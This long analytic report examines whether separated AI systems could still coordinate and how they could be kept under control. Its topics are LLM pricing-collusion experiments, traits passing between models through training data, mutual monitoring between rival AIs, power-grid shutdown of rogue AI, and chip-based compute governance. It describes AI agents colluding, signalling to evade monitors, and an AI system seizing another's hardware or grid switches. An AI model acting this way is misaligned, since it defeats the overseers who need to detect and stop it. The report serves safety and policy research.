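Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to coordinate. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in runs of 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should collude and no mention that its competitor was also a computer.

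The economists ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, which differed in a few lines. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the version that stressed profit led to higher prices, sometimes above a monopolist's, and to profits close to the maximum the firms could have earned together.

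Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war was part of the reason. When they rewound each run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. They also report similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the markets among themselves. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly improved the agents' instructions to raise profits. The agents then colluded more stably, including in markets new to them. A firm could cause such collusion merely by looking for the most profitable instructions.

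High prices alone don't prove collusion, however. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, note that a cartel lasts only if its members punish cheating. They test for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and comparing its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the original market. If both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut also moves to 1.63. In their game, a firm that cares only about current profit will follow 29% to 44% of a rival's cut, so a partial response may not be punishment.

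By this test, the programs that Calvano and colleagues studied do punish cheating, cutting their prices 1.3 times as much as the cheater did. Of nine language models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game without further training, only one punished cheating. Most of the others that kept prices high did so by following habits unrelated to the market, such as sticking to familiar numbers when the researchers changed the currency unit.

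The exception was GPT-5.2, in the set-up that Fish and colleagues had used, though only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. One model out of nine is little evidence of a trend, but GPT-5.2 was among the most capable of the nine.

Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. One model trained against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts. Another trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, and it learned to match price cuts. Each model then played against a copy of itself. Both pairs earned the same cartel profits, so it was impossible to tell from profits alone which pair could enforce them. Only the second pair could, and only in four of nine training runs.

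Whether separation would stop AI agents from keeping prices high depends on why they do it. If they enforce a cartel, hiding their prices from one another could break it up. If each agent keeps its price high out of habit, it would do the same behind an air gap, because it needs no information about its rivals.

### Which conditions matter in practice

Keppo and colleagues tested several conditions like Drexler's. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, a freely available model, and competed over many periods. The researchers varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profits over longer or shorter time spans.

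| Agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with good market data and one with little | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One large and one smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

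Coordination weakened when agents differed in patience, information or type of software, and when there was a fourth or fifth competitor. This mostly supports Drexler, but three agents reached higher prices than two, so his rule about numbers is not reliable for small groups. Fish and colleagues found that their results held when the firms used different pricing agents, which suggests that some kinds of difference matter more than others.

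The most worrying result for the parity argument came from pairing a large model with a smaller one. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, and together they did almost as well as two equally capable models. The gap in capability gave the pair a leader instead of making the weaker model resist the stronger one.

Keppo and colleagues measured prices, not enforcement, so Tran and Yu's criticism applies to their work too. Keppo's team defends this choice by arguing that high prices hurt customers whatever the agents' reasoning. This argument is reasonable for competition policy but less so for predicting how AI systems would behave in a conflict.

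All these experiments also involve a task that suits tacit coordination, because the agents have to settle on one number and they see the result after every round. A takeover would be more complicated, and the systems might have only one attempt. The experiments are therefore better evidence that separated systems could quietly divide up customers or resources than that they could plan a joint attack.

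### Traits that pass through data

Separated systems can also become more alike through their training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

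The researchers found the same effect with harmful tendencies. Models trained on harmless-looking numbers from a misaligned model sometimes became misaligned too. But the effect generally disappeared if the two models had started from different base models, the general-purpose versions that developers adapt for particular uses. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if two models begin with the same weights, a small step of training one on the other's output moves it towards the other.

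Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI systems can already send one another secret messages, even when developers trained them separately. Subliminal learning is a narrower effect that passes on a tendency rather than a deliberate message. It requires a developer to train one system on another's output, and it works reliably only between related models.

Developers often train models on the output of other models, and many companies build their systems on the same few base models. An air gap would not stop a trait from spreading between models if staff carried the training data across it, and a filter would not catch the trait because no single item in the data looks suspicious. A developer who wanted isolated systems to remain different would therefore also need to control where their training data came from.

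### Rivals that must watch one another

Brin's AI systems have to observe one another to catch misdeeds. But collusion is easier between systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can see each other's actions. In the pricing model, each seller keeps its price high because it knows its rival will notice a cut. Two AI systems that watched each other constantly could likewise enforce an agreement to report nothing, since each would learn at once if the other broke it.

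Limiting what an AI system sees would weaken an agreement to coordinate with other systems, as it did when Keppo and colleagues gave one agent less market data. But it would also make the system worse at noticing misconduct.

One possible answer is to have one system read another's records through a one-way link and report only to people, who would keep the watcher's identity secret. The watched system then could not reward the watcher for staying silent or punish it for reporting. Tomašev and colleagues similarly advise hiding the details of monitoring from the agents in their market.

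This conflicts with Brin's idea of rivals that hold one another to account, because each of his systems both watches and is watched. Two systems that watched each other would need a link in each direction, and each could signal to the other through its own records. Operators could avoid two-way links by having system A watch B, B watch C and C watch A, but a signal could still travel around the circle. They could instead use a watcher that no other system watches, but people would then have to check that system, the most trusted one, themselves.

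## Separating AI from shared energy and critical infrastructure

AI systems with separate chips and no way to exchange messages may still share an electricity grid with each other and the public. Engineers can keep AI out of the computers that run the grid, or give each AI system its own power supply. Neither measure accomplishes the other, because a data centre with its own power plant may still reach a utility's computers over the internet, and one that cannot reach them may still use as much electricity as a city.

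### How a data centre gets its power

A large data centre usually connects to the high-voltage transmission network. An on-site substation lowers the voltage, and the power then passes through batteries to the servers. If the grid fails, the batteries take over at once and carry the load until the backup generators, which usually burn diesel, have started.

A data centre can also have its own power plant, often a set of gas turbines. Engineers call this supply "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the meter that records what the utility sells. Some sites keep a grid connection in case the plant breaks down, and others have none.

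Powering a site without the grid is expensive because the owner must pay for spare generators, a cost that a grid spreads over all its customers. Suppose a site needs 500 megawatts (MW) from turbines of 100 MW each, and each turbine is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. Five turbines would meet the full demand only 77% of the time. With two spares, the site would still fall short for about 33 hours a year. Three spares would cut that to about three hours, but the owner would be buying 60% more capacity than the site needs. Private power therefore leaves equipment idle, as private chips do.

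Companies accept the cost partly because grid connections have become slow to get. In December 2025 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had requests to connect more than 225 gigawatts (GW) of large projects (ERCOT, 2025). By August 2026 the queue had reached 474 GW, and about 90% of its projects were data centres, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 GW. Many of the queued projects will never be built, and in September ERCOT put only 66.4 GW in its top tier.

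The queue omits sites that never ask for a connection, so it does not show how much new capacity will power itself. The evidence consists of individual projects. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, argues that the data centres companies are actually building have their own power and a customer. He cites a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without the grid, and the Stargate campus in Abilene, where six finished buildings can draw about 618 MW. His examples show that companies are building self-powered sites at a very large scale, but he gives no total, so they do not show what share of new capacity these sites make up.

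### Keeping AI out of the control room

Utilities run power stations and substations with operational technology, the computers that read sensors and open valves or switches. The most detailed official advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with other American agencies and the cybersecurity authorities of six more countries. It arranges AI uses by how close they come to the machinery.

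| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and moving parts | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for single machines | Small trained models balance loads or spot faults |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models warn operators of early equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Models predict maintenance and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents work on exported data |

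The agencies say that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for this equipment, because these models can invent information. They also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI without giving it a lasting connection back in. An AI might then analyze a generator's vibration readings and recommend a repair, but a person would have to order the repair. Where an AI adjusts equipment directly, they want points at which a person steps in and a way to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control.

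This advice is not legally binding, and it does not exclude AI from control, since level 1 models already act on machines. Human supervision of these models is also harder than the advice suggests. The agencies warn that a problem with an AI that controls equipment can escalate before an operator notices it. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant by hand, which would weaken manual operation as a fallback over time.

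Suppliers are another weak point. Makers of industrial equipment increasingly build AI into their products, and some devices need an internet connection to work. If many utilities bought devices that used one company's model, many parts of the grid would depend on that model. The agencies therefore advise utilities to ask where a supplier hosts its models, whether the device can work without a constant connection, and how to switch off the AI features.

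Nuclear plants apply the strictest version of this separation. In the United States, they commonly put their reactor safety systems in the innermost of several network zones, behind a one-way link that only lets readings out. The shutdown system typically has four independent sets of sensors and stops the reactor when any two detect that a limit has been passed. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods fall and stop the reaction. The one-way link is practical because the safety system needs no instructions from outside. An AI that balanced supply and demand across a grid would have to send commands, so it could not work behind such a link.

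Grid operators are beginning to use AI more widely. In January 2026 ERCOT launched a data and AI department to speed up AI adoption across the organisation, partly because its suppliers were delivering AI-based products. ERCOT described the department's work as data management, research and strategy, which belongs in the upper levels of the table.

Attackers are a more immediate reason for barriers. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reported that government agencies had warned of hackers using AI against industrial controllers in sectors including water and energy, and had urged operators to keep the controllers off the internet. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said on 30 November that it had responded to numerous intrusions by attackers using AI agents,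 some at critical infrastructure organisations. People directed these attacks, but a barrier that stops a hacker's AI tools would also obstruct an AI acting for itself.

Under a programme from May 2026 called CI Fortify, CISA told utilities to plan to run their control systems without any outside connection for weeks to months, and to assume that an enemy already has some access to those systems. According to POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, utilities with cloud-connected controls are probably a long way from being able to do this. A utility that had practised it could also cut itself off from a rogue AI. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that three US agencies have since listed ten voluntary practices for responding to rogue AI agents.

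An AI system could disturb a power grid without access to its control systems, because data centres use enough electricity that sudden changes in their demand can affect the whole grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at the same time, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid within moments. Grid operators must keep supply and demand equal at all times, so a sudden drop in demand is dangerous, as a sudden rise is. An AI that controlled the workload at several large sites could cause such swings on purpose. Giving those sites a private power supply would prevent this, but securing the utility's computers would not.

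### Who can disconnect a 500 MW site

Texas has some of the clearest rules on disconnecting large users. When a grid runs short of electricity, its operator orders utilities to cut off customers, which is known as load shedding. An executive of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that during the winter storm of February 2021, millions of Texan homes lost power while nearby industrial users stayed on. The state responded with Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025. The law covers sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, and regulators may lower that threshold, according to Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025).

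The Texas law gives the grid operator, ERCOT, two powers over large sites. The first is load shedding, in which utilities can disconnect the sites, which must install shut-off equipment before connecting. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, this applies to non-critical users on high-voltage lines that connect after 2025. The second power lets ERCOT have the utility order a site to run its backup generators or reduce its demand. The law allows this only after ERCOT has used nearly all its other reserves, and it requires "reasonable notice".

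This comparison uses two versions of a 500 MW data centre, which is about the size of five of the Abilene buildings. One is on the grid and has enough diesel generators to meet its full demand. The other runs on its own gas plant and has no grid connection. The times below are rough estimates.

| | On the grid, with backup | Self-powered |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cut the supply? | The utility, on ERCOT's order | The site's staff, or the company that supplies the gas |
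| How fast? | Under a second once someone opens the switch, after any notice | Minutes for staff; up to hours for the gas company |
| Does the AI stop? | Not while the diesel lasts | Yes, unless the site stores fuel or has backup |
| Who else loses power? | Nobody, and 500 MW becomes available to others | Nobody |
| What if nobody cuts it during a shortage? | Other customers lose 500 MW | Other customers lose no electricity |

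The last row shows why a private supply protects other people. During a freeze, a home with electric heating might use 4 kilowatts, so 500 MW would supply about 125,000 homes. If the data centre stays on the grid during a shortage, that many homes may lose power instead. The self-powered site takes no electricity from them, but a 500 MW gas plant burns roughly 100 million cubic feet of gas a day, which the power stations supplying those homes may need in a freeze.

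With the private supply, the utility can no longer disconnect the site, but under these rules disconnection was never a way to stop an AI. It is meant to protect the grid, and the 2025 law allows it only when electricity is short. Even then, the site may keep running on its own generators. At full load they would burn about three million litres of diesel a day, roughly 100 tanker lorries' worth, so the AI would depend on fuel deliveries within a day or two. COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas policy summary, notes that the law counts generators as backup if they can serve half the site's demand. A site with only that much backup would have to shut down half its work immediately.

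Some sites fall between the two versions because they take power directly from an existing plant that also feeds the grid. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senate Bill 6 requires these sites to have a "kill switch" that ERCOT controls. Sites that build their own plants and never connect to the grid have no such switch, so the most physically separate sites face the loosest rules.

Elsewhere, authorities have gone further and singled out one kind of computing. Hydro-Québec can require cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's grid company cut off miners altogether during a shortage. Both cases concerned electricity supply, but they show that a utility can treat computers differently from other customers if it knows what they are being used for. Ireland, by contrast, requires new data centres to bring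 their own generating capacity, which protects the grid but also equips the sites to run without it.

### The Texas pause of 2026

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection, and ERCOT stopped approving new data centres of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. According to *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (National Law Review, 2026), sites that run entirely on their own power, with no connection through ERCOT, "may not be subject" to the pause, though this is a lawyer's reading of the order, not an explicit exemption. A separate analysis by Pillsbury concluded that projects supplying some or all of their own power better fit the governor's policy.

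The state could also reach them through the air-pollution permits that gas plants need. On 21 September Abbott told the Texas environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres too. Campaign groups said that within days the regulator had sent out preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centres, though the governor's office denied that it had approved any permits. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November. As of 28 November, no public notice had ended the separate pause on grid connections.

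For almost two weeks in November, therefore, a developer could get a permit for a power plant but not a connection to the grid. The audit covered issues such as water use, tax incentives and electricity demand, and neither pause was about containing AI. Together, though, they gave developers a reason to build sites that no utility can disconnect. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until lawmakers passed new laws, so the incentive may change again.

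Government intervention in AI can push companies the same way. In *Build for the Off Switch*, Nieboer describes Anthropic withdrawing its Fable 5 model from all users after a US government directive. He expects firms that fear such a cut-off to want a model, chips, a site and an electricity supply that nobody else can interrupt. Many of these sites would be small and inside factories, banks or hospitals, where grid planners would find them harder to spot. His argument is speculative and concerns business continuity, but these firms would be paying for independence from the authorities that might one day need to stop an AI.

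### Shutting down what an AI depends on

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control, authorities should target the infrastructure it needs: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He calls these its survival dependencies. An AI would need all five to function at a global scale, although some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region.

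Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much they would harm society. Class 0 measures affect at most one facility, for example when a developer isolates its own system. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres or parts of a network. Class 2 measures are emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure, including electricity, across a wide area. He expects a class 2 shutdown to harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water, and would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control permanently.

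The method also depends on whether the AI resists. When several systems have merely interacted badly, as automated traders do in a flash crash, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset, like those that stop trading when share prices fall sharply. If an AI is trying to escape control, he recommends escalating step by step and keeping each measure in place until someone has confirmed the threat is gone. Otherwise, hidden copies could start again as soon as the power returned.

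He suggests that officials should adopt a class of measures only when the AI's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would do. A simple calculation shows what this means for separate power supplies. If officials think there is a probability p that an AI is dangerous, the harm that a shutdown would prevent is D and the shutdown costs C, then acting is worthwhile if

p·D > C

Suppose p is 20%. If stopping the AI means blacking out a region at a cost of $10 billion, the harm has to exceed $50 billion to justify it. If the AI has its own power plant and cutting it off costs only the owner $50 million, the threshold falls to $250 million, so officials could justify acting over a harm 200 times smaller. A private supply turns a class 2 measure into something close to class 0, as long as someone outside the company can carry it out.

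Gruetzemacher proposes that all large-scale energy generation keep a physical shutdown that people control and that nobody can bypass through software alone. Two people would have to confirm their identity in person before a restart. Such a shutdown on a data centre's own power plant would restore the outside control that leaving the grid removes. It would also create a new target, because a rival company or AI system with influence over the people holding the switch, or anyone else who controlled it, could shut down a competitor.

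His framework does not cover how authorities would detect or verify an incident, and he says the boundaries between the classes are vague. He also acknowledges that no single country could manage an AI spread over several. The private-supply calculation has the same weakness, because it assumes the dangerous AI is at one known site. If copies are running on ordinary computers elsewhere, shutting down that site's power plant achieves little.

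### Safety conditions on electricity supply

Governments could also use electricity rules to oversee AI systems before an emergency. A data centre that asks for hundreds of megawatts already goes through engineering studies and permits. Regulators could also ask which AI systems will run there, who can use them, and whether staff can shut down a risky system without cutting off a hospital's records stored at the same site. Independent auditors could check the answers, and a site that refused to cooperate might get less power or wait longer for it.

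This works because a very large site is difficult to hide or move, whereas a model's weights are easy to copy. Supporters of such rules see them as one layer among several and acknowledge their limits. Electricity is less concentrated than chip production, since almost any country can generate it. Companies could split their work between sites, move abroad or build private plants, so the rules would have to cover on-site generation as well. Grid operators have no expertise in judging AI, so another agency would have to do that. A government could also misuse the information to watch its opponents or favour particular firms.

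The first of these concessions matters most if AI systems are isolated. If every system had its own power supply, the regulator would not learn about it through a grid connection request. The remaining points of control would be air permits, building permits, fuel contracts and, most importantly, chips.

### Dependence as a check on AI

An AI that relies on people for electricity has a reason not to alarm them. It cannot safely turn against a utility's staff, fuel drivers or repair crews until it can replace them, and trying to replace them gives people more chances to notice. Gruetzemacher expects this kind of obstacle to deter an AI that plans ahead, provided it believes that people would really shut it down.

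Separation weakens this check only if it makes the AI independent of people as well as of other AI systems. The argument against monopoly requires only independence from other AI systems. A gas-powered site off the grid still needs a constant supply from a pipeline company, so people outside could interrupt it within hours. A site with solar panels and batteries needs spare parts but no fuel, and a nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, so either might run for months without outside help. All three sites would be equally isolated from rival AI systems.

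Dependence can also work against people, because the more a society relies on an AI, the harder it is to justify switching it off, even if the switch still works. The Texas shedding rule covers non-critical users, and there is a good case for keeping a data centre connected if it handles emergency calls or hospital systems. Gruetzemacher describes a gradual loss of control in which institutions come to depend on AI over several years while people lose the skills to do without it. A private power supply would not reduce this dependence, because people would still rely on the AI's work.

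A shared grid is also a check on AI systems only while people run it. If one system gained control of a utility's switches, it could cut off every rival connected to them, which would help it build a monopoly. It could not do this to rivals with private supplies. Those supplies would be safest for everyone else if people controlled the fuel and the shutdown switch and kept both outside the networks of the AI and its competitors.

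## Enforcing separation through control of computing hardware

A regulator could order AI companies to keep their systems on separate machines, but to check that they complied, it would need to know where the machines were and what connected them. Most ideas for finding this out come from compute governance, which regulates AI through chips and data centres. Its rules are meant to slow AI development or keep chips away from hostile states, so even rules that do this well may do little to keep one AI system off another's hardware.

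### Why chips can be governed

Chips are easier to regulate than software for four reasons. They are detectable, because thousands of them working together need a large building, cooling and a lot of electricity. They are excludable, because a chip, unlike a weights file, can be in only one company's building at a time. They are quantifiable, because a regulator can count them and multiply by their speed. Finally, very few firms make them.

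*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies AI chip production depends on. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that the chips need. A regulator with inspectors in these factories would see nearly every new AI chip, but would still have to find the ones already sold.

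Regulators measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Many proposals use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit. It performs 990 trillion FLOP a second at 16-bit precision.

### What each tool would do about a takeover

Suppose companies A and B each run an AI system in their own data centre. A's system breaks into B's machines and starts running copies of itself there.

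| Tool | How it works | Would it stop or reveal the copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Owners report where their chips are, how many they have and what links them | No, because the chips have not moved or changed owner |
| Location check | Each chip proves where it is | No, for the same reason |
| Licence in the chip | The chip runs only with a valid permit | Only if the permit names one AI system and the chip can recognise it |
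| Limits on links | Chips exchange data at high speed only within a fixed group | It would stop A's system from training on both sites at once, but not from running copies at B's |
| Cap on training | Nobody may use more than a set number of FLOP in one training run | No, because running copies is not training |
| Inspection | People or instruments check what the chips are doing | Yes, if they check which model is running |

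Registries, location checks and caps limit how much hardware anyone has or how much training they can do. Only licences, limits on links and inspection could keep two AI systems apart, and limits on links would do so only partly. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest slow cables as a way to allow ordinary use and prevent training. However, copies of an intruding system would still run on chips connected by slow cables. A slow link can also carry instructions, as the example of RAND's limits on outgoing data showed.

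Inspectors could catch the copies by repeating some of the work. Company B would declare which model its chips ran and on what inputs. The inspectors would choose pieces of that work at random, rerun them on chips they trust and compare the results. If A's system had displaced 1% of the declared work, a sample of 300 pieces would include at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. Repeating work cannot reveal undeclared jobs, so the inspectors would also need to confirm, for example from electricity use, that the declared jobs accounted for all the chips' time.

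### Three designs and their thresholds

Scher and colleagues want to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, through an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be free of oversight. Further training of an existing model would have a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP.

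Under the proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, had links faster than 25 gigabits a second or worked together on a task. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, including the links between the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. In a shorter version presented at a conference in 2026, Scher and colleagues note that the ban would start at slightly less computation than companies have already used to train released models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24.

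*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, September 2025) covers more kinds of hardware control. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" would let governments stop any training run above a threshold. One of the report's authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. The report cites thresholds from other proposals of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP a second for a cluster. A cluster of that speed, equal to about 101,000 H100s, could reach 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours, so monthly inspections could miss the whole run.

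Al Ramiah and colleagues propose technical measures that include caps built into chips, permits that a chip can check offline, fixed groups of chips and "model locking", which restricts how a company can deploy a model. They concede that hardware changes are among the measures not yet ready. Although the aim is to prevent large training runs, a fixed group of chips with a permit for one model would come close to an isolated substrate, but it would still lack its own power supply.

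Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on rivalry between states to prevent dominance. They reject the idea that one country should race to a "strategic monopoly", a lead in AI so large that it could dominate every other country. They prefer a multipolar world, in which several powers keep one another in check. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, a state's aggressive bid for dominance would lead rivals to sabotage its project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They also want governments to know reliably where high-end chips are, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states.

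This design keeps different countries' AI projects separate through threats, with no barrier between machines. It would do little about an AI system that took over its own country's shared computing power, unless other states noticed and treated that as a bid for dominance.

### How long the largest unmonitored cluster would need

The figures in the MIRI draft show how much protection the 16-chip limit gives. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform

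16 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

and so would reach the training ban after

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

They would reach the 10^22 reporting threshold in 7.3 days. Scher and colleagues get the same two figures by assuming that the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, the chips would take four years to reach the threshold for the ban.

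The cap on further training is much easier to reach. At the same rate, 16 chips would pass 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so someone who downloaded a powerful model could use unmonitored chips to modify it beyond the limit. The draft forbids this, but the size of the cluster would not prevent it.

### Chip-tracking law in late 2026

As of early December 2026, US law did not require AI chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March, would require this of exported chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Act, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

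The Act would let the Commerce Department choose a method. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves. One way to check a signal is to time it. Data travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within roughly 1,000 kilometres of it. A smuggler could delay the answer, which would make the chip look farther away, but could not speed it up.

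The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this. But in the week the bill cleared its last committee chairman, the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking where chips are.

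Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, quotes several weak points from the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Permitted methods include "periodic" audits, which can be announced in advance, and the department may choose not to record where the chips are. Rehman wants surprise inspections because owners who know an audit is coming can move chips out first.

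The Act would be of limited use for separation. It covers chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to American companies' data centres in the United States, and it would reveal only where chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that nobody could use the Act to switch off a diverted chip, and that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. No such requirement is in force. Scher and colleagues estimate that chip makers would need two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a state's secret attempts to defeat them.

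A rule that took effect on 19 November comes closer to what separation would need, because it concerns who uses the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a US licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with its precision. An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so the limit equals about 758 H100s, which could reach the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban in roughly 15 days.

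The rule adds up computing power across linked sites. These include sites that share resources, balance work between them or hold copies of the same data, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such a customer after the chips have arrived. A rule against AI monopoly would likewise need to total each user's computing power across every connected site. But the users in this rule are companies with a known headquarters, and an AI system that quietly took over other people's accounts would not show up as a customer.

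### Training spread over distant sites

Newer training methods let each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their results, so they don't need to exchange data constantly. Combining results every 100 steps cuts the traffic between sites about a hundredfold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research that has achieved reductions of this size, and reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves doubt that limits on links will stay useful.

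In about a month, 24 clusters of 16 H100s could reach the amount of computation that the MIRI draft bans, if dividing the work among them lost no efficiency. The chips would cost $12 million, which many companies could afford. Each cluster would be small enough to avoid registration if its owner hid what it was doing. A customer might do the same with rented chips by splitting a job among several cloud providers, much as money launderers split large deposits.

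*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a developer working under tight constraints. Each site has 16 H100s and a home internet connection of 100 megabits a second, and the developer has at most two years. Regulators monitor internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and heat, and they inspect suspicious buildings. Sending one terabyte at that connection speed takes about 22 hours, so sites training a model of that size could exchange it in full only about once a day. They would need to compress their updates or combine them rarely, and either can reduce what the model learns.

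The draft agreement legally covers chips spread across several sites, because it treats chips that work on the same task as one cluster however slow the links between them. Finding the sites is harder. *Beyond Training* (2026) says each site's computing and network use can look the same as ordinary, non-AI work. As a fallback, it proposes controlling the chips themselves, so that buyers of hundreds of H100s would attract attention even if they never put them in one building. The communications scholar Mueller doubts that this can work in general, because he considers AI a form of distributed computing, which he thinks no government could control completely.

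This weakness matters most for separation after a barrier has failed, because an AI system that had gained control of scattered machines could train across them and would not need to capture a large data centre.

### Cheaper training

If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a fixed limit on cluster size will soon allow much more capable systems. The table applies this trend to the 16-chip limit.

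| Years after the agreement | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10^24 FLOP run from year 0 | Cluster that would still need two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 731 days | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 244 days | 5.3 |
| 2 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 9 days | 0.2 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the threshold whenever tests showed that a model had matched earlier ones with less computing power. This would work for a while, but by the third year the panel would have to regulate single chips. Scher and colleagues similarly conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so they propose restricting the research itself. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods.

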